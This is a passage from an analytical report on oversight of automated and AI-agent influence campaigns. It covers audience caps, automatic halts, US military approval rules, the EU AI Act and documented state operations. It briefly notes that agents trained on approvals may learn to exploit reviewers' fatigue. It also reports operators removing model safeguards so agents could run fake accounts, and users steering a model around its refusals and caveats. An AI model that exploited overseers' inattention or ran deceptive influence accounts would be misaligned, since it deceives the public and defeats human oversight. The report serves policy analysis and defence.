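Knight had a strong reason to prevent its mistake, because it bore the losses, but it still failed to. An operator whose campaign misleads people may lose nothing, because the harm falls mainly on the audience. Knight's trades also affected other people. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors paid more than they otherwise would have. Their losses are the closest parallel in that morning's events to a harmful message's effect on its readers, and later selling the shares Knight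 had accumulated did not repay them.

### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers get tired and out of practice, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared people are to take over from it.

The claim combines a temporary loss of attention with a lasting loss of skill. Strong laboratory evidence shows that attention fades within a session, but it usually recovers after a break. A lasting loss of skill is more serious and harder to prove, though Patriot offers some support. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied over 12 years. However,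 the briefing attributed this to training that focused on ballistic missiles, and Hawley says the Army also cut crews' training and used less experienced people after the 1991 Gulf War. The skills faded from lack of practice, which the Army could have fixed without changing the machine.

There is little direct evidence about AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no new experiment. They cite developers' accounts of losing concentration and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with help is quite different from supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity doesn't show that anyone would miss an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people checking an agent's work, but only after the agent had finished. The participants all worked for one large technology company,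 and the study covered a single system.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair but doesn't settle whether people can learn the new task. A proper test would follow the same supervisors for months, plant errors for them to find, and have half of them regularly work without the agent. The paper recommends planted errors and unaided practice as remedies, so an operator that adopted them could collect this evidence.

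Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent trained on people's approvals may learn to exploit their fatigue. The danger would be greater still with a human on the loop if the system counted every message that nobody stopped as a success, because it would then treat the supervisor's inattention as approval.

The evidence so far gives reason to expect that supervisors will get worse without breaks and practice, but not that agents will inevitably ruin their performance. At Knight, senior staff were watching when the market opened and saw the position grow, so fatigue was not the main problem. Better-rested staff with the same monitoring tool would have had the same trouble.

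### Limits that don't depend on anyone's attention

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. An operator can likewise set limits on a campaign before it starts and have ordinary code enforce them.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it costs | What it leaves open |
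|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on volume | Messages published per day | Reach, especially when news breaks | How far each message spreads |
| Cap on audience | People who receive a message directly | Slower delivery of useful messages | Sharing, and how strongly people react |
| Approved themes | Subjects and claims | Freedom to respond to events | Tone, targeting and the effect of repetition |
| Small trial release | People exposed before the first check | Time | Rare harms, and harms that build up across a crowd |
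| Automatic expiry | How long the operator keeps sending a message | Staff time to renew good messages | Copies and memories |
| Trading-style halt | How long a measured warning sign can continue | False alarms that interrupt useful messages | Harm that doesn't affect the measure |
| Comparison group | The share of the audience exposed | Some people miss useful messages | Harm to everyone else before the results arrive |

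A cap on volume can depend on how many people are available to read the messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. With its ten reviewers, the imaginary campaign could publish at most 9,600 messages a day, less than half of its 20,000.

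Approved themes work only if they are narrow. The Tornado matched Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile partly because the definition was much broader than the known threat from Iraq required. A theme as broad as "vaccine safety" would similarly allow both reassuring and frightening messages. A list of approved claims is more restrictive, but the software that matches messages to the list will make mistakes.

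A trial release can miss rare harms. If 1,000 people see a message and none of them is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, sending the message to 200,000 residents would harm about 600. A trial also has to use the part of the system that might fail. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the stock exchange programme that would use it did not start until 1 August, so the fault had little chance to appear before then.

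If messages and campaigns expire by default, they stop when the supervisor does nothing. A notice that a clinic has run out of vaccine could expire at midnight unless someone renews it, and the whole campaign could stop each morning unless someone restarts it. A supervisor's inattention would then lead to silence, which is usually less harmful than an unchecked campaign. But supervisors can come to renew out of habit, just as they can with approvals.

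US stock exchanges usually stop all trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening. A campaign could also pause automatically when hourly complaints reach a set number. Suppose the health department normally gets four complaints an hour and sets the threshold at ten. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone would stop a round-the-clock campaign about once every five days. A bad message that tripled complaints to 12 an hour would trigger the halt in its first hour about three times in four. With a higher threshold, there would be fewer false alarms, but more bad messages would get through without a halt.

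A comparison group is the only one of these limits that can show what the campaign did to people. The department would choose some residents at random, send them nothing, and later compare their vaccination rate with everyone else's. This could reveal that a popular message was discouraging people from getting vaccinated. Some residents in the comparison group would still hear the messages from other people, which would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. Choosing whole districts at random would reduce this problem but make the comparison less precise. If the aim is to change an opinion, the department would still need large surveys, which are so slow that the software can send many more messages before its operators learn what effect the earlier ones had.

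How well these limits work depends on who can change them. A cap restricts very little if the software can raise it, or if a manager can raise it whenever a campaign is going well.

### How a cap on audience bounds the worst case

Suppose the health department's software can text 100,000 residents a day, or about 4,200 an hour. It generates a new message that accidentally persuades 5% of readers not to get vaccinated. If staff take six hours to notice and stop it, about 25,000 people will have received the message and 1,250 will have decided against vaccination.

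Now suppose that no new message may go to more than 2,000 people until an employee has looked at the results and raised the cap. At most 100 people would be put off. Even if the message persuaded every reader, the number could not exceed 2,000 unless someone passed it on. This limit holds even if the department doesn't know that the message is harmful. To do as well by watching, a supervisor would have to notice the problem and stop the software within 29 minutes.

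Sharing weakens the bound. If each reader passes the message on to an average of r new people, and each of them does the same, the total number of readers is

2,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 2,000 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1.

| New readers per reader (r) | Total readers | People put off at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit except the size of the population | No useful limit |

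The cap is therefore strong for text messages that few people forward and weak for posts that might go viral. The department can't set r, but it can choose a channel where sharing is rare and estimate r from earlier messages.

The cap must also cover all untested messages together. If the software tried 50 new messages at once, each on a different group of 2,000 people, it would reach 100,000 people without breaking the rule for any one message. Knight similarly had limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

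The cap would also delay good messages, which would stop at 2,000 people until someone had checked the results, perhaps for a day. That delay is tolerable for a flu reminder, but dangerous if the department needs to warn residents about a contaminated batch of vaccine. The department could write and approve an emergency warning in advance, with only the batch number left to fill in, and exempt it from the cap.

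## What approval do military rules and law require?

Doctrine, Pentagon directives and federal law govern what the US armed forces may send to foreign audiences, so they have less freedom than a city health department, which can choose its own caps and decide who may raise them. These rules specify in detail who must authorise a message, but contain much less about who must notice and correct unwanted effects.

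Some of the rules are not public. The governing instruction, the Department of Defense's *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)* (2016), is a controlled document, and its public page gives little more than the title. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint doctrine, *Military Information Support Operations* (November 2014).

### From proposal to release

To publish a post, a military team must work under a program, a basic plan that lists the objectives, the audiences, the themes to stress and avoid, the media, and the people who may approve products. The plan also states whether the United States will acknowledge the messages. Within a program, the team designs series, each containing all the messages and actions meant to change one audience's behaviour in pursuit of one objective.

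| Step | Who acts | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the program | Staff of a combatant commander, who leads US forces in a region such as Africa | Objectives, audiences, themes, media, attribution |
| Review it | The Joint Staff, then the assistant secretary of defense for special operations, who consults other departments | Whether it fits national policy |
| Approve it | The defense secretary if it belongs to a wider plan; the under secretary for policy if it stands alone | Whether operations of this kind may take place |
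| Order it | The defense secretary, through an execute order | When forces may act and who may approve each series |
| Write the series | A MISO unit | Wording, media and timing, with tests of whether the audience understands and accepts the argument |
| Approve the series | The unit's commander, then staff sections, then the commander who holds the delegated authority | Whether this series may go out |
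| Release and assess | The unit, with help from intelligence staff | Whether to keep or change the series |

After a program is approved, forces must still wait for the execute order before acting. Under U.S. Air Force (2016) doctrine, final authority to approve themes is normally held at the national level but usually delegated to regional or task force commanders.

The commander's lawyer advises throughout. The doctrine lists matters to check, including the authority to send the messages, copyright, broadcasting regulations, the ban on treachery in war and agreements with the host country. A lawyer can judge most of these from the plan and the text, without knowing how anyone will react. Planners are supposed to evaluate the psychological effects of military actions and minimise unintended consequences.

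Embassies are involved mainly at the planning stage. Programs must support the embassies' plans for their countries, and the plan or program specifies when the ambassador must agree. In peacetime the ambassador directs the work of US agencies in the country and may restrict MISO there. Other departments can recommend changes, but the group that coordinates with them at a regional command has no veto.

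The procedure suits small, slow campaigns. In one of the doctrine's examples, a five-person team in Guatemala worked with three Marines in the summer of 2012 to plan and develop five radio messages against drug smuggling. According to the doctrine, the messages had good effects within weeks, including a change in the smugglers' routes. However, US and Guatemalan forces were intercepting the smugglers' boats at the same time, which would also make smugglers change routes.

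The US military already uses a form of campaign-level approval, because commanders approve series. The doctrine requires approval before production begins, and in 2012 someone could read all five scripts first. A language model that answers strangers writes its text after approval, so a commander would have to either approve limits on what the model may write or have every reply sent back for approval, a choice that did not exist when the 2014 doctrine was written.

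A program can also outlast the conditions in which officials approved it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Africa Command Military Information Support Operations* (2025) found that the command was still working under a program approved in September 2018. Under the governing 2016 instruction, commanders should review programs every two years and revise them as needed. Under guidance from October 2023, the assistant secretary also reviews all ongoing operations annually, and another 2023 instruction says commands must record every series in a shared system. The inspectors examined three of the command's series from fiscal year 2024 and concluded that staff had planned, conducted and measured them as required. The public version is heavily redacted, so it contains almost nothing about how audiences responded.

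### How long does it take?

The Joint Chiefs say an "uncomplicated, rapid" approval process is crucial and warn commanders against adding unnecessary staff reviews. They set no deadline and don't say how long approval usually takes.

In Breaking Defense's *Speed, AI, and The Platform That Makes It Operational* (2026), Chris Stangle claims that a platform can get from a warning sign to orders for a response in two to eight hours. Stangle is a retired officer who once commanded the Army's 4th Psychological Operations Group. He now works for Peraton, a contractor that develops AI tools for this work, so this is a vendor's claim. The article reports no trial. It gives two weeks as the slow alternative but no evidence of how common that is.

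In Stangle's timetable, software detects a change and raises an alert within half an hour, then drafts a packet of documents by the second hour. Lawyers, intelligence staff and other reviewers receive the packet at the same time and have until the fourth hour to review it. The software then plans how to distribute the message, and the commander chooses among three options between the fifth and eighth hours.

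Some of the time saving is plausible. Stangle blames delay on unclear ownership, reviewers working one after another, missing standards, fear of risk and incomplete packets. An office could fix most of these problems without AI.

The other time savings carry risks. The software marks possible legal problems and scores the risks before anyone reads the packet, which encourages automation bias. It also drafts the commander's options. A simulation replaces the "murder board", a panel of colleagues who attack a plan to find its weaknesses. A simulated audience is a poor substitute for the panel if it misses the rare reactions that matter most.

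The workload would grow too. Stangle says a team can now handle three to five packets at a time, and that with the platform each member of the team could handle ten to twenty operations. A team of five would go from at most five packets to at least fifty. If one lawyer received fifty packets in an eight-hour day, the lawyer would have less than ten minutes for each. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in 2024 that the Army was already short of psychological operations soldiers because it had not recruited, trained or kept enough to meet demand.

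Stangle promises that no AI-generated message will reach an audience without human approval. Approval within eight hours would be fast for a planned series of messages, but a stranger who asks an account a question will not wait that long for an answer. In that time, the hypothetical campaign with 1,000 automated accounts would publish about 6,700 messages.

### The accounts exposed in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Twitter and Meta removed a network of fake accounts that had promoted US interests abroad for about five years. Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory analysed the accounts that August in their report *Unheard Voice*. The accounts posed as news outlets and ordinary people in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world, and some used computer-generated faces. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumed countries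 of origin, and Meta later reported links to people associated with the US military.

The accounts appear to have persuaded few people. The average tweet got about half a like, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military.

One tweet claimed that relatives of dead Afghan refugees had seen bodies returned from Iran with organs missing. A defence official told *The Washington Post* that such a tweet, if it came from US Central Command, would violate doctrine and training. Under the doctrine, a commander should have approved the series it belonged to, but no public record shows who did, or whether anyone read the tweet before it was posted.

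The operators also failed to control what happened when outsiders identified the accounts, which gave Russia, China and Iran evidence that the United States was using methods it condemned. In September the *Post* reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had ordered the commands to give a full account of their online psychological operations. The platforms had removed the accounts by then, so the review served to correct the system and could do little about the messages already posted.

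### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Reuters uncovered a more dangerous case in June 2024. From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts to tell people in the Philippines not to trust Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions. Many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin.

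Senior leaders chose this course. China was offering vaccines to poorer countries before the United States did, and military leaders in the region wanted to damage China's standing. According to Reuters, at least six senior State Department officials objected, partly because they thought a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. Their objection might once have stopped the campaign, but in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in psychological operations against China and Russia.

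The fault lay in the purpose of the posts. A person checking them would have found them consistent with that purpose, and the people best placed to object to it had lost their veto.

The campaign also took a long time to stop. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had spotted the fake accounts and that their posts about COVID-19 broke its rules, but the campaign continued. The White House ordered an end to anti-vaccine messages in the spring of 2021, and the operation wound down by the middle of that year. Many of the accounts stayed on X until 2024, when the company removed them after Reuters asked about them. In those three years, anyone who searched for the slogan could still have found messages that the US government had ordered stopped.

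Nobody knows how many people the campaign deterred from getting vaccinated. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, against a target of 70 million, but vaccines were scarce and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had damaged trust a few years earlier. The military could have used a comparison group to estimate the campaign's effect, but it would have had to measure how many people the campaign had persuaded to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic.

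According to Reuters, a Pentagon audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done a poor job of hiding the accounts' origin and that military leaders had not kept enough control over contractors. The first finding concerns concealment, not harm to Filipinos. The Pentagon did tighten its rules by withdrawing the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors and by restricting messages aimed at whole populations. In early 2024, the same contractor won a $493 million contract to continue clandestine influence work. That July, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had admitted "missteps" to the Philippine government and said its oversight had greatly improved.

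The new restriction on population-wide messages, like the audience caps in the vaccination example, limits the damage even if no one foresees it. The embassy's role adds a reviewer who has local knowledge and does not answer to the commander. Neither safeguard helps if another secret order can remove it.

### Internet operations without settled standards

The Pentagon had warnings about its internet operations well before either exposure. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Effectively Planned and Executed Military Information Support Operations* (2016) approved of the planning of operations against Islamic State but found that web-based work needed formal processes and procedures.

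In 2018 US Special Operations Command set up a centre where teams from the regional commands could run information operations together. Two years later a council of senior officers endorsed 17 improvements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2022) found that nine were still incomplete. Staff had not written the handbook on internet-based operations, and another office that shared responsibility for it told the inspectors it had not been tracking the task. A draft of new doctrine was ready, but its year-long consultation could not begin until the Joint Staff published a different document.

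The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Special Operations Command Joint Military Information Support Operations* (2023) found that the centre met commanders' basic needs but had no set of standards for web operations and no way to enforce any. The policy offices had not supplied enough policy or actively supervised the work, and nobody had enough authority to make the teams comply. The inspectors recommended limits and quality checks on operations that hide the American role. The under secretary for policy agreed but didn't explain what he would do, so the inspectors listed the recommendations as unresolved. Two years later, the inspectors still applied the 2014 doctrine in their Africa Command evaluation.

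The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 2021 that the Pentagon should improve its leadership of information operations. It also wanted guidance on training leaders to make decisions when an opponent is interfering with their information. In July 2025, the GAO reported that the department planned to finish this guidance by June 2026.

Better approval alone also could not have ensured that operations had their intended effects. RAND's *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012) describes operations in Afghanistan that ranged from very successful to counterproductive and became less effective as Afghans tired of foreign occupation. An approved message could stay the same while the audience's view of its sender changed. A later study, RAND's *Information Operations*, found little progress on measures of effectiveness in the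 five years after 2010. Lack of effort was not the whole explanation, because the military task force in Afghanistan had a dedicated assessment team of social scientists, media analysts and cultural advisers who used surveys, focus groups and interviews.

### The 2025 request for AI agents

Special Operations Command has since looked for software that would do much more of the work. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of technology that the command hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. Along with cameras and sensors, the list included MISO software built from AI agents "with specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". It also mentions suppressing "dissenting arguments".

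According to the document, the command wants such a system because the internet moves too fast for military staff to engage an audience adequately. A program could let the command "control narratives and influence audiences in real time". It is hard to imagine staff approving each message, because people who are too slow to write a reply would usually be too slow to approve one. The "specialized roles" in the published passage belong to the software agents, and the passages that Biddle quotes assign no task to a person.

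Dan Lessard, the command's spokesman, told Biddle that the Pentagon's Responsible AI framework requires human oversight and decision-making for all such systems, and that the command's internet operations do not target Americans. His statement and the document are compatible if people decide on the campaign while agents write the messages. Under the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, staff should exercise appropriate judgement and care, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. A human-on-the-loop arrangement could satisfy both principles without anyone reading a message before it goes out.

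The command has listed such a system among those it wants, but whether it has bought one is not publicly known. Meanwhile, policy has moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he told officials to add "any lawful use" wording to the department's AI contracts, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits.

RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) supports giving influence staff generative AI and criticizes the lack of investment and unity of effort. According to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*, RAND also wants oversight from the top, for efficiency and a common approach. Such oversight could stop two commands from buying the same tool even if nobody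 checked the effects of the tool's messages. In 2024 Austin Coombs, an Army psychological operations officer, argued at West Point's Modern War Institute that military policy often lacked the detail soldiers needed to use AI ethically and effectively. He wanted clear boundaries on acceptable uses and protocols for overseeing the tools.

### Does the directive on autonomous weapons apply?

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control of machines is Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

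The directive covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It almost certainly doesn't cover software that publishes posts, because such software uses no force. An official who wanted to let 1,000 AI accounts operate autonomously would therefore not need the senior review that might be required for an autonomous missile.

The exclusion is reasonable for the testing rules, which concern problems such as a weapon selecting the wrong target, but it is harder to defend for senior review. The vaccine campaign could have contributed to deaths even though it used no weapons, and no officials outside the chain of command gave it a second review.

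### What US law requires

Under US law, a government activity meant to influence conditions abroad is covert action if the government intends to hide its role. Covert action requires a written finding from the president and may not be intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The definition excludes traditional military activities, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether secret online influence counted as one.

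In section 1631 of the defence authorisation act passed in December 2019, Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment, including outside areas of active fighting. It classed these operations as traditional military activities, so the president does not have to sign a finding for each one.

In return, the Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones. At 20,000 messages a day, the imaginary campaign would publish 1.8 million between briefings. The committees can cut funds or change the law, but they can't halt a campaign while it is doing harm.

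A separate statute bars the Pentagon from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless another law authorises it. As Biddle notes, the internet makes compliance hard to guarantee. The operator controls the original post, but not whether a reader in Manila shares it with a cousin in California.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains an unusual rule, because whether someone has broken it depends on the effect on the audience. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

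- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A campaign of fake personas that frightened people away from a life-saving vaccine could plausibly meet all of these. The health department's forty accurate notices about vaccine shortages probably would not, even if they led residents to give up on vaccination, because they were not designed to deceive. Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator would have to show that the messages impaired people's judgement, and surveys that can detect small changes in opinion need tens of thousands of people.

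Article 14 requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, unless people are not directly exposed to the output. Designers must enable a supervisor to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must help her stay aware of automation bias. The obligations for this category have yet to take effect. Even when they do, they could not ensure that she is alerted when the problem is with the audience rather than the software.

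Approval can weaken one of the Act's protections. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that a machine produced it. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An operator that uses human review may therefore tell readers less than one that doesn't, which makes sense only if the review is thorough.

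Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, so none of these rules apply to an army's own campaign. A contractor that used the same system for a commercial client would lose the exemption for that use.

Civilian operators can still find gaps in the Act. In *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move*, Mako (2026) criticises it for having no category for coordinated groups of agents, and says guidance treats agents as just another interface to existing tools. He wants regulators to examine how agents coordinate as well as single pieces of content. His criticism fits the simulated campaign in which agents coordinated through shared goals, because each of their posts might have complied with the rules. His article is an opinion piece, however. Article 5 can cover harm to a group of people,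 so a coordinated campaign does not escape the Act merely because many agents took part.

### British, NATO and Chinese rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence comes closest to imposing a duty to consider effects. Its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires staff to assess an AI system's good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life. The policy covers defence AI generally, which should include influence software. The requirement is a general principle and doesn't specify how many messages someone must read or how soon anyone must check the results.

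NATO's doctrine defines psychological operations as directed at "approved audiences", so the choice of whom to influence also needs approval. Under NATO's 2021 AI strategy, people should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch systems off. The Joint Chiefs specify that US channels usually approve US messages even under a multinational command, so American forces in a NATO operation would still seek approval mostly from Washington.

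China's published rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a military unit that used a model to address foreigners would seem to fall outside them. Chinese military regulations have treated public opinion warfare and psychological warfare as part of the army's political work since 2003, which places them under Communist Party control. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) testified to a congressional commission about how the Chinese military views the use of generative AI to manipulate social media. No public Chinese document sets out an approval chain comparable to the American one, so outsiders can't tell how many people check a message or whether anyone outside the chain of command may object.

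### What AI companies forbid

The companies that make language models have their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit covert influence operations, and since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on state-linked campaigns it caught using its models. Government customers may get different terms. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. Anthropic announced exceptions in 2024 that let selected agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but those agencies are still banned from using them for disinformation campaigns.

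A powerful customer can press a supplier to change such terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The company's two stated objections did not include influence operations. If "any lawful use" becomes the standard wording, a supplier's ban on disinformation would do little to restrict an operation that section 1631 permits.

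A company can also enforce its terms only where it can see what customers do. The small models that produced Olejnik's extreme personas ran on consumer hardware, where their makers could not monitor their use. An operator that the large companies turned away could use one of these models, and no outside party could cut off its access.

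## What have state campaigns run with AI shown?

In 2026 Iran and China each ran an influence campaign with AI agents built on Chinese "open-source" models, the Indian Express reported in September. Anyone can download and modify these models, and no company could withdraw them. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and rapidly filled them with false posts about politics, with little human involvement. In most of the other state campaigns that came to light that year, people used AI but made the main decisions themselves. Comparing these cases gives a rough idea of whether autonomy brought a larger audience and how much the people in charge knew about that audience.

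### Agents that opened their own accounts

US officials and security researchers said the campaigns had deployed hundreds of AI agents. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. The Iranian agents posed as ordinary residents of big American cities, spread popular memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Tagging takes little effort, and a single reply from a politician can carry a message far beyond the network.

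The public evidence for this is thin. The officials spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the subject, and they described accounts but named none that an outsider could check. The United States had been at war with Iran that year, which gave its officials a reason to stress the threat. Still, security researchers reported similar findings, and the officials and researchers did not blame every campaign on a hostile state. They traced two others to private companies in Israel, one of which, IntelEye, said it had been testing the safety of AI models.

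It isn't clear whether minimal human involvement meant that someone in Tehran was watching the agents' posts and could stop them, or that nobody was. Either way, people had already chosen the target country, the political line and the model, and had decided to remove the safeguards. The agents then apparently chose what to write and whom to answer. The operators could have described the campaign accurately in general terms without knowing what the agents were posting at a given time.

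The Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, which would be about 200 each if 400 accounts had shared them equally. The total matches the scale of Telley's 2018 forecast of machines that would affect tens of thousands of people at once, but following an account takes little effort and is weak evidence of an effect. The figure doesn't show how many followers read the posts, followed several of the accounts or were themselves fake. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026, so any effect on the midterm elections that November would have had to last at least four months.

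Less is known about the Chinese agents. Other Chinese campaigns of the period had human staff. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, which worked for provincial-level government clients. One campaign from China that month tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had achieved a meaningful breakout.

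### Campaigns in which people chose the line

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. In the state cases, people supplied the subjects and the argument, and Claude did much of the writing and planning.

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, gave Claude topics along with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, which Claude turned into scripts, briefings and posts. Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station, broadcast the material every day, and local news outlets also carried it. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded the station in 2017. Anthropic believes that the user was the local coordinator for Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner and that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly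 controlled since late 2023.

The coordinator also used Claude to manage the staff. Claude wrote a scoring system for employees' articles, a three-strikes dismissal procedure, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It then recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the coordinator gave the criterion a neutral name and carried on. This gave the operator tight control of output, but loyalty scores don't show whether listeners believed the broadcasts.

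Claude refused the coordinator's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The coordinator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected those people, but it didn't stop the campaign. An operator running a downloaded model with the safeguards removed doesn't face this obstacle.

Four other users worked for Russian state media. One, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another wrote captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and at least one of these went on air. Professional editors already ran these newsrooms, and Claude took over part of a sub-editor's work.

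In one of the state-media cases, Claude marked certain claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Human-in-the-loop review normally relies on a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but here Claude's draft was more accurate than the version the user wanted. As with the Zurich experiment on Reddit, human approval makes deception more thorough when the approver intends to deceive.

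The Iranian cases in Anthropic's report involve three state-aligned propaganda institutions, which used Claude mostly for planning. Claude wrote manuals, designed personas and drew up schedules for amplifying posts. One user said that the role of Iran's cultural attachés should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the messages. The work still took many people. A command room in Mashhad ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. It paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

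The campaign that came closest to automatic repetition targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, and Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user gave a Claude persona a file stating the mission, and the persona worked from that file in hundreds of sessions. The operation also included about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Writing the instructions once greatly reduces the supervision needed, but any error in them would affect all the later work.

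### A fake think tank and seven fake journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two operations that reached people mainly through organisations and publications instead of networks of fake accounts. OpenAI called the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* describes the email that began Dark Clark's best-documented success. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported on one such event and a Polish report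 followed. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

The operators controlled the email and, apparently, some of the story's placement. They could not control whether a headteacher would believe the email or whether a politician 11,000 kilometres away would comment on the story. The politician may already have held the same view of Bandera's admirers, so although his reaction shows how far the story travelled, it is very weak evidence that the story changed anyone's mind.

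The same operation ran a think tank called the Social Research Center under the name of an invented director, Mia Clark. Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* says it presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. It hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing who employed them. Lautman says it produced more than 60 articles, many with original research. Honest researchers make a front more believable, but they also write what they find, so the operators gave up some control of the text.

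Some of the fakes drew official responses. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* describes a fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a state water company employee supposedly said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied it. A denial counts as public comment by officials and can spread a rumour to people who had never heard it, but it also tells them the rumour is false.

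The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also used AI to generate fake material, but KJZZ reports that this was a minority of their work.

Bogus Bylines used AI more for the messages themselves. The operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, had it tailor them to particular editors and asked it to write the emails pitching them. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that nearly 100 articles on US-Iran tensions appeared under seven false names in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of them. Another outlet was the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

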